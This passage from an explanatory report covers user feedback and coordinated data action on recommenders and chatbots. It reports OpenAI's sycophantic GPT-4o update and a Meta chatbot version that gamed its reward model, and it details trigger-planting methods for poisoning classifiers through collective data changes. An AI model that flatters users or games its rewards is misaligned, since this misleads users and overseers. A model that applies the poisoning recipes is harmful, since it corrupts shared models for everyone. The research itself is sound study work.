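The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders mainly through Articles 27 and 38, which Trattner summarises. Article 27 requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have to influence them. Where a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not use profiling. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

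Under an Article 38 option, behaviour no longer steers the feed, because the system does not use a profile. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* criticises most very large platforms for making these options hard to reach or "non-sticky", meaning the choice does not persist. It calls on the European Commission to enforce Article 27 and to encourage platforms to let users choose third-party recommenders.

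The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further on how long users' choices should last. They recommend that young users be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms meet their legal duties to protect minors. Trattner wants the same attention to lasting effects for users of all ages, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission is preparing.

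## When ordinary reactions retrain a system without anyone intending it

Most people react to a feed or a chatbot without trying to change it, but the system learns from those reactions too. Together, the reactions can change its behaviour in ways that neither its users nor its developers chose.

### The sleep reminders

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded friendly clips, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the campaign had the opposite effect.

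The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the reminder clips' scores for each of these users until one clip had appeared in their feed. Everyone else received the normal feed, where a reminder could still appear if it scored well enough without the bonus. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day.

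About 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. The treatment group then used the app more.

| Measure | Difference in campaign week | Difference afterwards |
|--|--|--|
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +0.8 to 1.0% for six weeks, then none detectable |
| Time in the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% in the first week, falling to +3.6% in the eighth |
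| Time watching live streams | None detectable | None detectable |

The later figures for total time are close to the edge of statistical significance, but those for late-night use are well clear of it.

These averages include the four in five treated users who never saw a reminder. If the campaign affected only the people who saw a clip because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent that week. This is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip among the roughly 400 videos an average user receives each day. The reminders may have worked as intended on people who had not used the app at night the week before, whose late-night use fell by about 2 per cent, but the evidence for this is weak.

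### How one clip could change a feed

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because these users rarely saw such videos, their ordinary viewing gave the system too little evidence to correct the mistake. Changing what a recommender shows also requires work, such as retraining, so the system may not correct small discrepancies. The bonus then showed these users a celebrity, and their reactions gave the system enough evidence to change their feeds, even after the bonus ended. In effect, the campaign served as exploration, although the clips had a different purpose.

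The paper's mathematical model makes the threshold explicit. Let *m* be the system's estimate of a user's interest in celebrity content, *θ* the true interest and *ω* the weight the system gives to new evidence. On average, the new estimate is:

new *m* = (1 − *ω*) × *m* + *ω* × *θ*

The system changes the feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold, Δ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 0.10, *θ* is 0.50 and Δ is 0.10.

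| Source of evidence | Weight *ω* | New estimate | Change | Result |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Ordinary viewing | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Feed stays the same |
| Viewing during the campaign | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Feed changes |

This calculation doesn't take the clips' message into account. If someone watches a whole clip of a singer pleading with viewers to go to bed, the system records that they watched a video of a singer.

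### Other explanations

Luo and colleagues could not observe the recommender's estimates, so they inferred the change from what users were shown. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of treated users' feeds than of control users' feeds, and anime a 2.5 per cent larger share. The share was 2.4 per cent smaller for videos about books and 1.8 per cent smaller for videos about cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment, as one would expect if the recommender had revised its estimates for these users.

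Luo and colleagues tested whether the clips had instead worked as advertisements that made people want more entertainment. To do this, they separated what the system recommended from how often users played what it recommended. An advertisement for celebrity content should mainly have made people play more celebrity videos. But treated users became more likely to play videos in almost every category, and the increase had no clear link to how closely a category was related to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues can't fully exclude the possibility that the clips made people fonder of the app as a whole, but they point out that treated users did not watch more live streams, which are outside the video recommender.

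An effect of the time of day remains possible. The recommender takes the hour into account when it scores videos, so people who stay up later may receive more of the videos it scores highly at night. If those include more games and fewer books, extra late-night use could change the mix of videos even if the system's estimates of people's interests stayed the same. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this.

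Two other results fit the proposed mechanism poorly. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6 per cent in the weeks after the campaign, far less than that of games. The mechanism also predicts the largest effect on users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but weaker evidence that the recommender's learning was the reason.

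### What the control group can and cannot show

The treated and control users shared one model, as paired test accounts do, so comparing them can't show that the model changed. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe "system-wide shifts in content distribution". Any lasting difference between the groups must come from something particular to each user, such as their profile or habits.

The treated users' reactions may well have changed the shared model, for instance by raising the scores of certain videos for everyone. The control group's feeds would then have changed too, and comparing the groups would subtract that change. Suppose the campaign added five minutes to treated users' nights and, through the shared model, one minute to control users' nights. The measured effect would be four minutes.

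Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. This is right if the shared model pushed both groups in the same direction. But if the new recommendations bored the control users and cut their nightly use by a minute, the measured effect would be six minutes instead of the true five.

The researchers expect any such spillover to be small, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and each person's profile depends mainly on their own history. This is plausible, but they did not measure the spillover. Measuring it would have required training a second version of the model without the treated users' data.

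### ChatGPT's flattering update

A change to a chatbot's underlying model can reach every user within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

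OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two posts about the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

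Ordinary reactions can retrain a system even when people don't change how they vote. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how much weight the developer gives to the ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|--|--|--|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
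| 20% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Once the ratings have more than 40 per cent of the weight, training makes flattery more likely. The users in this example only rated the answers they saw and never asked for a flattering chatbot.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive reactions. The user trial's measures included thumbs ratings. If users' ratings favoured flattery during training, they would favour it in the trial too, so the trial was a poor check on the new signal.

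How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post compares versions of the model trained with and without the ratings. The company still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI was monitoring their feedback in the days after the release and later thanked those who had spoken up.

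### Why a Meta team would not train directly on reactions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would leave a heart or a thumbs-up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

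The team decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, because a chatbot could learn to raise its predicted score without giving better replies. It found four biases:

| What the team found | Problem for training |
|--|--|
| Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer | The score favours long answers over asking what the user means |
| Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common | The score favours flattery |
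| The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between activities, such as romantic role play and making images | The score can reflect the activity instead of the quality of the reply |
| Earlier messages already show whether the user is pleased | The score can reflect the mood of the conversation instead of the latest reply |

Nie and colleagues connect the second bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported.

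The annotators' judgements did not prevent every problem either. In conversations with real users, the main reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. In internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a week-long live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and those who did used the chatbot 2.9 per cent less. Version 12 had become better at scoring well on the reward model than at pleasing people, and its use of emojis had risen sharply. The team now treats an unusually high score from the reward model as a warning.

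The team still uses the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing a conversation, but only to help choose which of several replies the model writes to the same message becomes a training example. This limits how much the predictions can change the model, since they can only select from replies it already writes. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, had gone further and used predicted hearts as a direct reward.

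Users' behaviour still guides the project as a whole, because the team judges each version by how much people use it. If flattery keeps people chatting, a flattering version could do well by this measure even though no thumbs-up had directly rewarded the flattery.

A chatbot's style can also drift without any ratings. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations.

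### Complaints, praise and polite thanks

People also give feedback in words, for example by asking a chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart it has just drawn. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two large public collections of chats. It made up more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations, and most of it was negative.

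Praise was a misleading sign of quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. When Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In one of the two collections, many praised exchanges were attempts to get the chatbot to break its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers the chatbot should not have given.

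The team then trained two small models on the feedback. Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones improved one model but made the other worse on long, complex questions. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. For the collection that better reflects everyday use, showing the stronger model the complaints made both small models better on short questions but worse on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear.

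In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such studies underestimate the value of feedback because AI judges often fail to recognise the improvements. They asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one. When the larger model fixed a problem only with the comment, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer to the one written without the comment just 34 per cent of the time.

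These figures depend on another AI judge, which decided whether each problem had been fixed. On the real conversations, human checkers agreed with it only slightly more than by chance. Agreement was much higher in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. The comments helped there too. The study shows that users' comments contain useful information for correcting an answer, but the researchers did not retrain a model on them.

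Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that many comments should not influence a shared model. They used an AI model to judge whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9 per cent would. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. That preference belongs in the person's own profile, because training the shared model on the complaint could give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

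Politeness causes a different problem, because people thank an assistant that has failed them. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models spent simulated days shopping or handling customer service for simulated users, then trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one shopping experiment, a separate model judged success from the user's reaction and mistook polite resignation for approval. Three of the five shopping models collapsed after the first night's training.

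A more careful judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models stayed close for two weeks to the performance of a model trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined slowly, apparently because so few attempts passed the stricter test that the models had little to learn from.

Customer service was harder because the customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Interpreting their words better could not have solved this. The users were simulated and the models tiny, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial chatbots, but real customers often cannot tell whether a chatbot has done what they asked either.

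Some of the noise comes from the design of the feedback tools. Working with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. They found that the tools were often hard to find and used unclear wording. They also note that a vote for or against an answer doesn't show which part the person was judging. A thumbs-down on a correct but rude reply looks the same as one on a polite reply with a wrong date.

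Users' errors and odd preferences don't all average out, even across millions of people, because many users share biases, such as a liking for flattery, and the few who leave ratings are untypical. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found with small open models that a single ordinary user's ratings can change how a model trained on feedback answers everyone.

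## The mathematics of coordinated data action

People can also try to change a shared model together. In the toy example from the first section, about 30,000 of a million users had to skip football clips to lower the shared average by 0.01. A smaller group can achieve more by choosing a pattern that is rare in other people's data instead of trying to move the average, because little other data will then counteract its own.

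In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group of users needs to be to alter a learning system's behaviour by changing their data in an agreed way. They call such a group a collective.

### The framework

In their model, each person supplies one data point, which consists of some features and a label. In their main example, the features are the text of a freelancer's résumé and the label is a skill, such as web development. The collective holds a share α of the data, and its members all change their data points by the same rule. The platform then trains on the mixture:

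training data = α × changed data + (1 − α) × ordinary data

The result is a classifier, a model that predicts a label from the features. Hardt and colleagues ask how the collective's success, *S*(α), grows with its share of the data, α. The critical mass is the smallest share at which some strategy reaches a given level of success.

Signal planting is one of two main goals a collective can pursue. Members teach the model to link a chosen pattern, the signal, with a target label. The signal might be an invisible watermark or an unusual formatting mark. Each member adds it to their features and switches their label to the target label. Success is the share of people who would receive the target label if they added the signal after training.

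In signal erasing, members want the model to ignore some piece of information. Video creators, for example, might want the length of a video to have no effect on its ranking.

Hardt and colleagues had gig workers in mind, but they note that the model also fits consumers. A viewer's features could be their watch history, and the label could be the video they choose next, so the viewer controls both.

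### How large a collective needs to be

For planting, Hardt and colleagues prove a minimum level of success:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × *q* × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε)

Here *q* is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, so a rare signal has a low *q*.

The label gap, Δ, measures how strongly the ordinary data favour another label over the target label. It is the largest difference, across all sets of features that contain the signal, between the probability of the most common label and that of the target. Δ is 0 if no other label is ever more common than the target, and 1 if some set of features always comes with the same wrong label.

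The last quantity, ε, measures how far the learner is from optimal. An optimal learner has an ε of 0 and always predicts the most common label for the features it receives. Any other learner behaves as an optimal one would on somewhat different data, and ε limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two datasets. The formula requires ε to be below one half.

With an optimal learner and the worst-case label gap of 1, the last fraction equals 1 and the guarantee is 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × *q*. To see why, suppose there are a million résumés and α is 1 per cent, so 10,000 members have added the signal and the target label. If 0.1 per cent of the other 990,000 résumés also contain the signal, then in the worst case all 990 of them have another label. The model predicts the most common label for each exact set of features, so these 990 résumés can override the target label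 for at most 990 of the members' résumés. That is 9.9 per cent of the members' total, which leaves a guaranteed success rate of 90.1 per cent.

If 1 per cent of ordinary résumés contain the signal, there are 9,900 opposing résumés, and the guarantee falls to 1 per cent. The last column below shows the share that guarantees 90 per cent success, found by rearranging the formula. The true critical mass may be smaller.

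| Ordinary data containing the signal | Guaranteed success with 1% of the data | Share that guarantees 90% success |
|--|--|--|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 50.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A collective may do much better than its guarantee. If the label gap is 0.2 instead of 1, a signal found in 1 per cent of ordinary data still guarantees 80 per cent success, because the ordinary résumés that contain it mostly cancel one another out.

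A poor learner weakens the guarantee. In the case that gives 90.1 per cent with an optimal learner, an ε of 0.1 lowers it to 87.6 per cent and an ε of 0.4 to 50.5 per cent. (Hardt and colleagues revised their analysis of imperfect learners after Etienne Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, pointed out a mistake in it.)

The share α is measured over the training data, so timing matters. Suppose a collective makes up 1 per cent of users and acts for one month, and the platform trains on ten equal months of data. The collective then supplies only 0.1 per cent of the data, and its guarantee falls from 90.1 to 0.1 per cent. If the platform later discards that month's data and trains a new model from scratch, the planted link disappears.

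### Fixed labels and erased signals

Members can't always change their labels. If a client or the platform assigns them, a member can add the signal only when their data already have the target label. With an optimal learner, the guarantee becomes:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*) / (*p*α)] × *q*

Here *p* is the lowest probability of the target label for any set of features in the ordinary data. With α at 1 per cent and *q* at 0.1 per cent, the guarantee is 90 per cent if *p* is 0.5, but only 10 per cent if *p* is 0.1. In real data *p* may be close to zero, since some résumés are very unlikely to belong to a web developer. Hardt and colleagues suggest leaving the most extreme cases out of the calculation and accepting a small penalty.

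To erase a signal, members keep their features and change their labels. Each chooses the label that is most likely when the unwanted information is left out. The creator of a long video, for instance, would give it the rating typical of similar videos of any length. The guarantee is:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − [2(1 − α) / α] × τ − ε / [(1 − ε)α]

In this formula, τ is the average amount by which the unwanted information changes the probability of a label. If the learner is optimal, α is 1 per cent and τ is 0.001, the collective is guaranteed about 80 per cent success. But erasing is much more sensitive to the learner's errors than planting, because the formula divides ε by the small share α. An ε of 0.01 removes the guarantee. In the 90.1 per cent planting example, the same error would lower the guarantee by only about 0.2 percentage points.

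Erasing also requires members to know which labels are typical. Members can't learn this from their own data alone, so they have to pool it, and a larger collective will make better estimates.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict up to ten IT skills from each résumé. They repeated the training more than 2,000 times with collectives of different sizes.

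As the signal, the team inserted a small dash that the résumés did not otherwise use after every 20 words. After training, they added the dash to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the target skill. They tested three target skills: database administrator (which applied to 11 per cent of résumés), web developer (23 per cent) and software developer (50 per cent).

| What members could change | Result | Share of training data needed |
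|--|--|--|
| Text and label | Consistent control of the model's predictions | Well below 0.5%, or fewer than 125 résumés |
| Text only | Target skill among the predictions | About 1%, 2% and 5% for the three skills |
| Text only | Target skill as the top prediction | No consistent success |

The three shares in the second row each correspond to about a tenth of the résumés that had the target skill.

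Hardt and colleagues suspected that members who could change only the text failed to control the top prediction because *p* was too small. To check, they gave random labels to part of the training data, so that every kind of résumé had some chance of being labelled with the target skill. Success increased sharply even when they randomised only a small fraction. Real data often contain many weak patterns and few strong ones, which should also make planting easier.

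The other results mostly agree with the theory. Success was lower when the model had trained for fewer rounds and was further from optimal. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, presumably because the dash was equally rare no matter how often a member used it.

However, the theory overestimates how well the smallest collectives do. The dash was absent from ordinary résumés, so *q* was zero, and the formula would guarantee complete success to a single member, but in practice the model needed dozens of examples to learn the link reliably. The experiment used one kind of model on a fixed set of résumés, and nobody was trying to stop the collective. A platform might notice a strange dash after every 20 words and remove it before training.

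### Working out the chances in advance

The formulas depend on *q* and Δ, which describe other people's data, but members may want to know their chances of success before they risk changing their own data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) derives guarantees that a collective can calculate from its members' original data and the total number of users.

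Members first count how often each relevant set of features occurs among themselves, and with which labels. They use these counts as estimates for the whole platform and allow for sampling error. For an estimate based on *k* people, the margin of error is:

√[ln(1/δ) / 2*k*]

Here δ is the risk the members will accept of the error exceeding this margin. If δ is 0.1 per cent, the margin is 5.9 percentage points with 1,000 people and 0.6 points with 100,000. A collective with 10 per cent of a small platform may therefore be unable to guarantee any success, even if it would succeed.

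Gauthier and colleagues simulated a platform that collects data on a million cars and rates each as excellent, good, average or poor. The collective wanted SUVs with certain features to be rated poor. Its signal fixed every feature of the car except the country of manufacture, so the collective had to outweigh the ordinary data separately for each country. In such a case, the guarantee rises in steps as the collective grows, once each time it outweighs the ordinary data for another country.

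The guarantee required about 10 per cent of users, or 100,000 people, for the collective to have a significant influence, but just under 5 per cent was enough in the simulation. The gap was wider for a third goal that Gauthier and colleagues call unplanting, in which members only try to prevent a particular label, in this case "excellent". The guarantee again required about 10 per cent, but about 3 per cent was enough. A collective that kept recruiting until the guarantee applied would therefore recruit two or three times as many people as it needed.

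The same percentage of users gives a stronger guarantee on a larger platform, because the collective has more data for its estimates. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that large platforms may be more vulnerable. For planting, though, better estimates only help members predict their success, because the strategy doesn't use them. The collective also has to find more people to reach the same percentage. Ten per cent of two million users is 200,000 people, four times as many as ten per cent of half a million.

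The calculation assumes that members are typical of all users before they change their data. Gauthier and colleagues admit that this is often untrue, since people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, show that the guarantees still hold when members are somewhat unusual, but weaken in proportion to the difference. The collective would need outside information to know the size of that difference.

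### The learning algorithm and privacy protection

A collective's success also depends on how the platform trains its model. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues examine this in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024). Because the members' data are unusual, a learning algorithm that concentrates on the examples it gets wrong might give a collective more influence than its size suggests, while one that discards unusual examples would give it less.

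Differential privacy also makes planting harder. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a trained model, meant to stop outsiders from learning about that person by studying the model. In the simplest version, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^*b*, where *b* is the "privacy budget". If *b* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1.

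The limit is much looser for a group because the individual factors multiply. With the same budget, 100 people acting together could change a probability by a factor of up to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The privacy guarantee therefore leaves room for collective action, but the usual method of achieving that guarantee hinders such action.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) study that method in *Crowding Out the Noise*. In ordinary training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. The private version limits the size of every push, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total.

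Clipping, which limits how strongly any one example can push the model, reduces the advantage of extreme data. Suppose a collective wants to move the model to particular parameter values, and each ordinary example pushes the model away from them with a strength of 1. If each of the collective's examples can push back with a strength of 99, the collective needs only 1 per cent of the data to balance the rest. If the platform clips every push to a strength of at most 2, the collective needs a third of the data.

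A large collective can still overcome the noise. Suppose the platform processes 1,000 examples at a time, and ten come from members who all push in the same direction as hard as clipping allows. If the noise is typically ten times as strong as one member's push, it is as strong as the ten pushes combined. With 40 members, the combined push is four times as strong as the noise. Over a long training run, the noise also partly cancels out because it points in a new random direction at every step, while the members' pushes add up.

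Solanki and colleagues prove that the collective's guaranteed success falls as privacy protection becomes stricter. They found the same trend when they trained neural networks on several datasets, although a collective could still succeed under strict privacy. Their mathematical analysis assumes that the collective sees the current model at each training step and can choose new data in response, which real users can rarely do.

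A platform that adopts differential privacy to protect individuals also becomes less responsive to organised groups, whether or not it intends this. Users may therefore have to give up some of that protection to gain influence.

### When members make mistakes

In the work described so far, every member follows the rule perfectly, which is unlikely in a group of thousands. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions. Members were supposed to insert a curly bracket after every 20 words, but some used the wrong character, put the bracket in random places or did both. In some tests they also chose a random label instead of the target label.

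Mistakes with labels did the most damage. When the collective held 0.5 per cent of the training data, its success fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 60 per cent as the share of members who got both the character and the label wrong rose to 50 per cent, the highest rate tested. When members made mistakes only in the text, a collective of this size did almost as well as it did with no mistakes. Using the wrong character was worse than putting the right one in the wrong place, so an organiser should probably spend more effort explaining which character to use than where to put it.

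A small, accurate collective can beat a larger, careless one. The team trained each model on 20,000 résumés, which gives these approximate numbers for one comparison:

| Collective | Résumés changed | Changed correctly | Changed wrongly |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.25% of the data, 10% errors | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.5% of the data, 40% errors | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The smaller collective did better although it had fewer correct résumés. The larger group's incorrect résumés must therefore have worked against it, because if they had no effect, the larger group would have done better. An organiser who recruits quickly but explains the task badly could make the collective less effective with each new member.

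The size of the effect depends on the task. When members could change only the text, success declined more gradually as mistakes increased, but these collectives needed many more people to start with. The experiment also treated mistakes as independent. If an organiser circulated one wrong instruction, many members would make the same mistake and could plant a different signal.

### Rival and allied collectives

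Several collectives may try to influence the same model, perhaps without knowing about one another. Fans might promote an artist while another group tries to reduce that artist's reach. In the counting argument, a rival's data cancel the members' data in the same way as opposing ordinary data do. For an optimal learner, *Sync or Sink* gives this guarantee for the first of two collectives:

*S*(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂ / α₁) × *q*₂ × Δ₂ − [(1 − α₁ − α₂) / α₁] × *q* × Δ

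The two collectives hold shares α₁ and α₂ of the data. Of the new quantities, *q*₂ is the share of the rival's data that contains the first collective's signal, and Δ₂ is the label gap in the rival's data. If both collectives are the same size and use the same signal for different labels, both quantities equal 1 and the first collective's guarantee disappears. If the rival is half as large, the guarantee is at most 50 per cent. A rival with a completely different signal has a *q*₂ of zero and should do no harm beyond replacing some ordinary data.

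Experiments with language models show more interference. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues had two collectives plant signals in the same résumé classifier. In some cases, a collective's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent when it acted alone to nearly 25 per cent when both acted at once.

Groups that used the same character for different skills greatly reduced each other's success, as the formula predicts. But in another case, both groups lost much of their success even though they used different characters. *Sync or Sink* suggests that the model may have treated the characters as similar. A language model generalises from one rare symbol to another, whereas the counting argument treats every distinct set of features separately. This could also explain why members who used the wrong character and a random label harmed their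 own collective so much.

Other collectives can also help. Battiloro and colleagues build on *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) to extend Gauthier's guarantees to any number of collectives. For each collective, their calculation adds the data from others that link its signal with the same label and subtracts the data that link its signal with a different label.

Suppose one collective holds 1 per cent of the data, an ally with the same signal and label holds 0.5 per cent, and a rival with the same signal but another label holds 0.8 per cent. If the signal has only one form and never occurs in ordinary data, the first collective's label leads the rival's by 0.7 percentage points. Without the ally, the lead would be only 0.2 points, which sampling error or a poor learner could easily erase.

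A collective can calculate its guarantee without knowing exactly what other groups are doing, but the guarantee is weaker when it knows less. If it holds 1 per cent and knows only that other groups hold 2 per cent in total, it has to assume that they all oppose it, so it can guarantee nothing. If it then learns that most of them are allies or use unrelated signals, it may regain a guarantee. Battiloro and colleagues confirmed that their guarantees held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census data.

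Groups that share a broad aim also have to decide what counts as joint success. If a collective with 2 per cent of the data succeeds 90 per cent of the time and one with 1 per cent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, their average success rate, weighted by size, is 70 per cent. A stricter measure counts only the least successful group's rate, which is 30 per cent. An alliance that aimed for the highest average could neglect its smallest group.

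### Why anyone would join

Even when a collective of the right size would succeed, people may prefer to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic model of this free-riding problem by the economist Mancur Olson. Joining costs each person *c*, in time, fees or risk. Members receive a benefit equal to the collective's success, *S*(α), while outsiders receive a fraction γ of that benefit without paying. One more person barely changes the outcome on a large platform, so a self-interested person joins only if:

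*S*(α) − *c* > γ*S*(α), which means *S*(α) > *c* / (1 − γ)

The table below gives the thresholds when the burden of joining equals a tenth of the benefit of complete success. The last column shows the result of the planting guarantee for an optimal learner, the worst-case label gap and a signal found in 0.1 per cent of ordinary data.

| Share of the benefit that outsiders receive (γ) | Success needed before joining pays | Members needed on a platform of a million |
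|--|--|--|
| 0 | 10% | About 1,110 |
| 0.5 | 20% | About 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 50% | About 2,000 |
| 0.9 or more | Joining never pays | None would be enough |

Once a collective passes its threshold, everyone has a reason to join and it can sustain itself. The first members lose more by taking part than they gain, because the collective's success is still too low. An organiser could compensate them until the collective is large enough, or rely on people who care about the cause for other reasons.

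How much outsiders benefit depends partly on the strategy. A planted signal works for anyone who knows it. In the résumé experiment, the model assigned the target skill to résumés it had not been trained on, as long as they contained the dash. An outsider who discovers the dash can therefore wait until the model has learned the link, then use it without having helped to plant it. Members could keep the signal secret, but this becomes harder as the group grows. Erasing a signal makes free-riding even more tempting, because if a platform stops penalising long videos, every creator of long videos benefits equally.

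The benefit also depends on how much the model's prediction affects people's lives. *Performative Prediction* (2023) considers a platform that promotes a seller's offering when the model gives it a favourable label. If promotion adds an amount β to the seller's income and the signal itself doesn't deter customers, members gain *S*(α) × β on average. If promotion is worth €200 a month and the success rate is 60 per cent, the average gain is €120 a month. If promotion is worth only €5, the same success rate yields €3, which may not justify the effort of changing a résumé or a product page.

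Adding an invisible mark may take only a few seconds, so even a small gain could justify joining. Sitting through videos they dislike is a greater burden on viewers, and the benefit of a better feed is harder to measure in money.

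## Coordinated action tested on recommender models

The guarantees for collectives apply to classifiers. A recommender shows only its top-ranked items, so a collective gains nothing by lifting an item from 5,000th place to just below the cut-off. Two studies have tested whether groups can push an item above the cut-off, one with songs and the other with books. Both studies were offline. The researchers trained models on stored data and did not show the resulting recommendations to listeners or readers.

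### Where to put one song

Music services use automatic playlist continuation to suggest songs to follow those already in a playlist. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist's new song by adding it to their existing playlists.

The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on 980,000 playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. They kept another 20,000 for validation and testing. Like the retrieval step in X's feed, the model matches embeddings, in this case of songs and playlists.

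Each member of the collective may make only one edit to a playlist. This means the Levenshtein distance between the old and new playlists, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, can be at most 1. The edit is always to insert the chosen song, so an average playlist of 66 songs gains a 67th and is otherwise unchanged. The limit keeps the playlist pleasant to listen to and distinguishes the tactic from older attacks that flood a recommender with fake accounts.

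Members can still choose where to insert the song. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the position determines which songs it will link with the new one. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried two ways of choosing the position.

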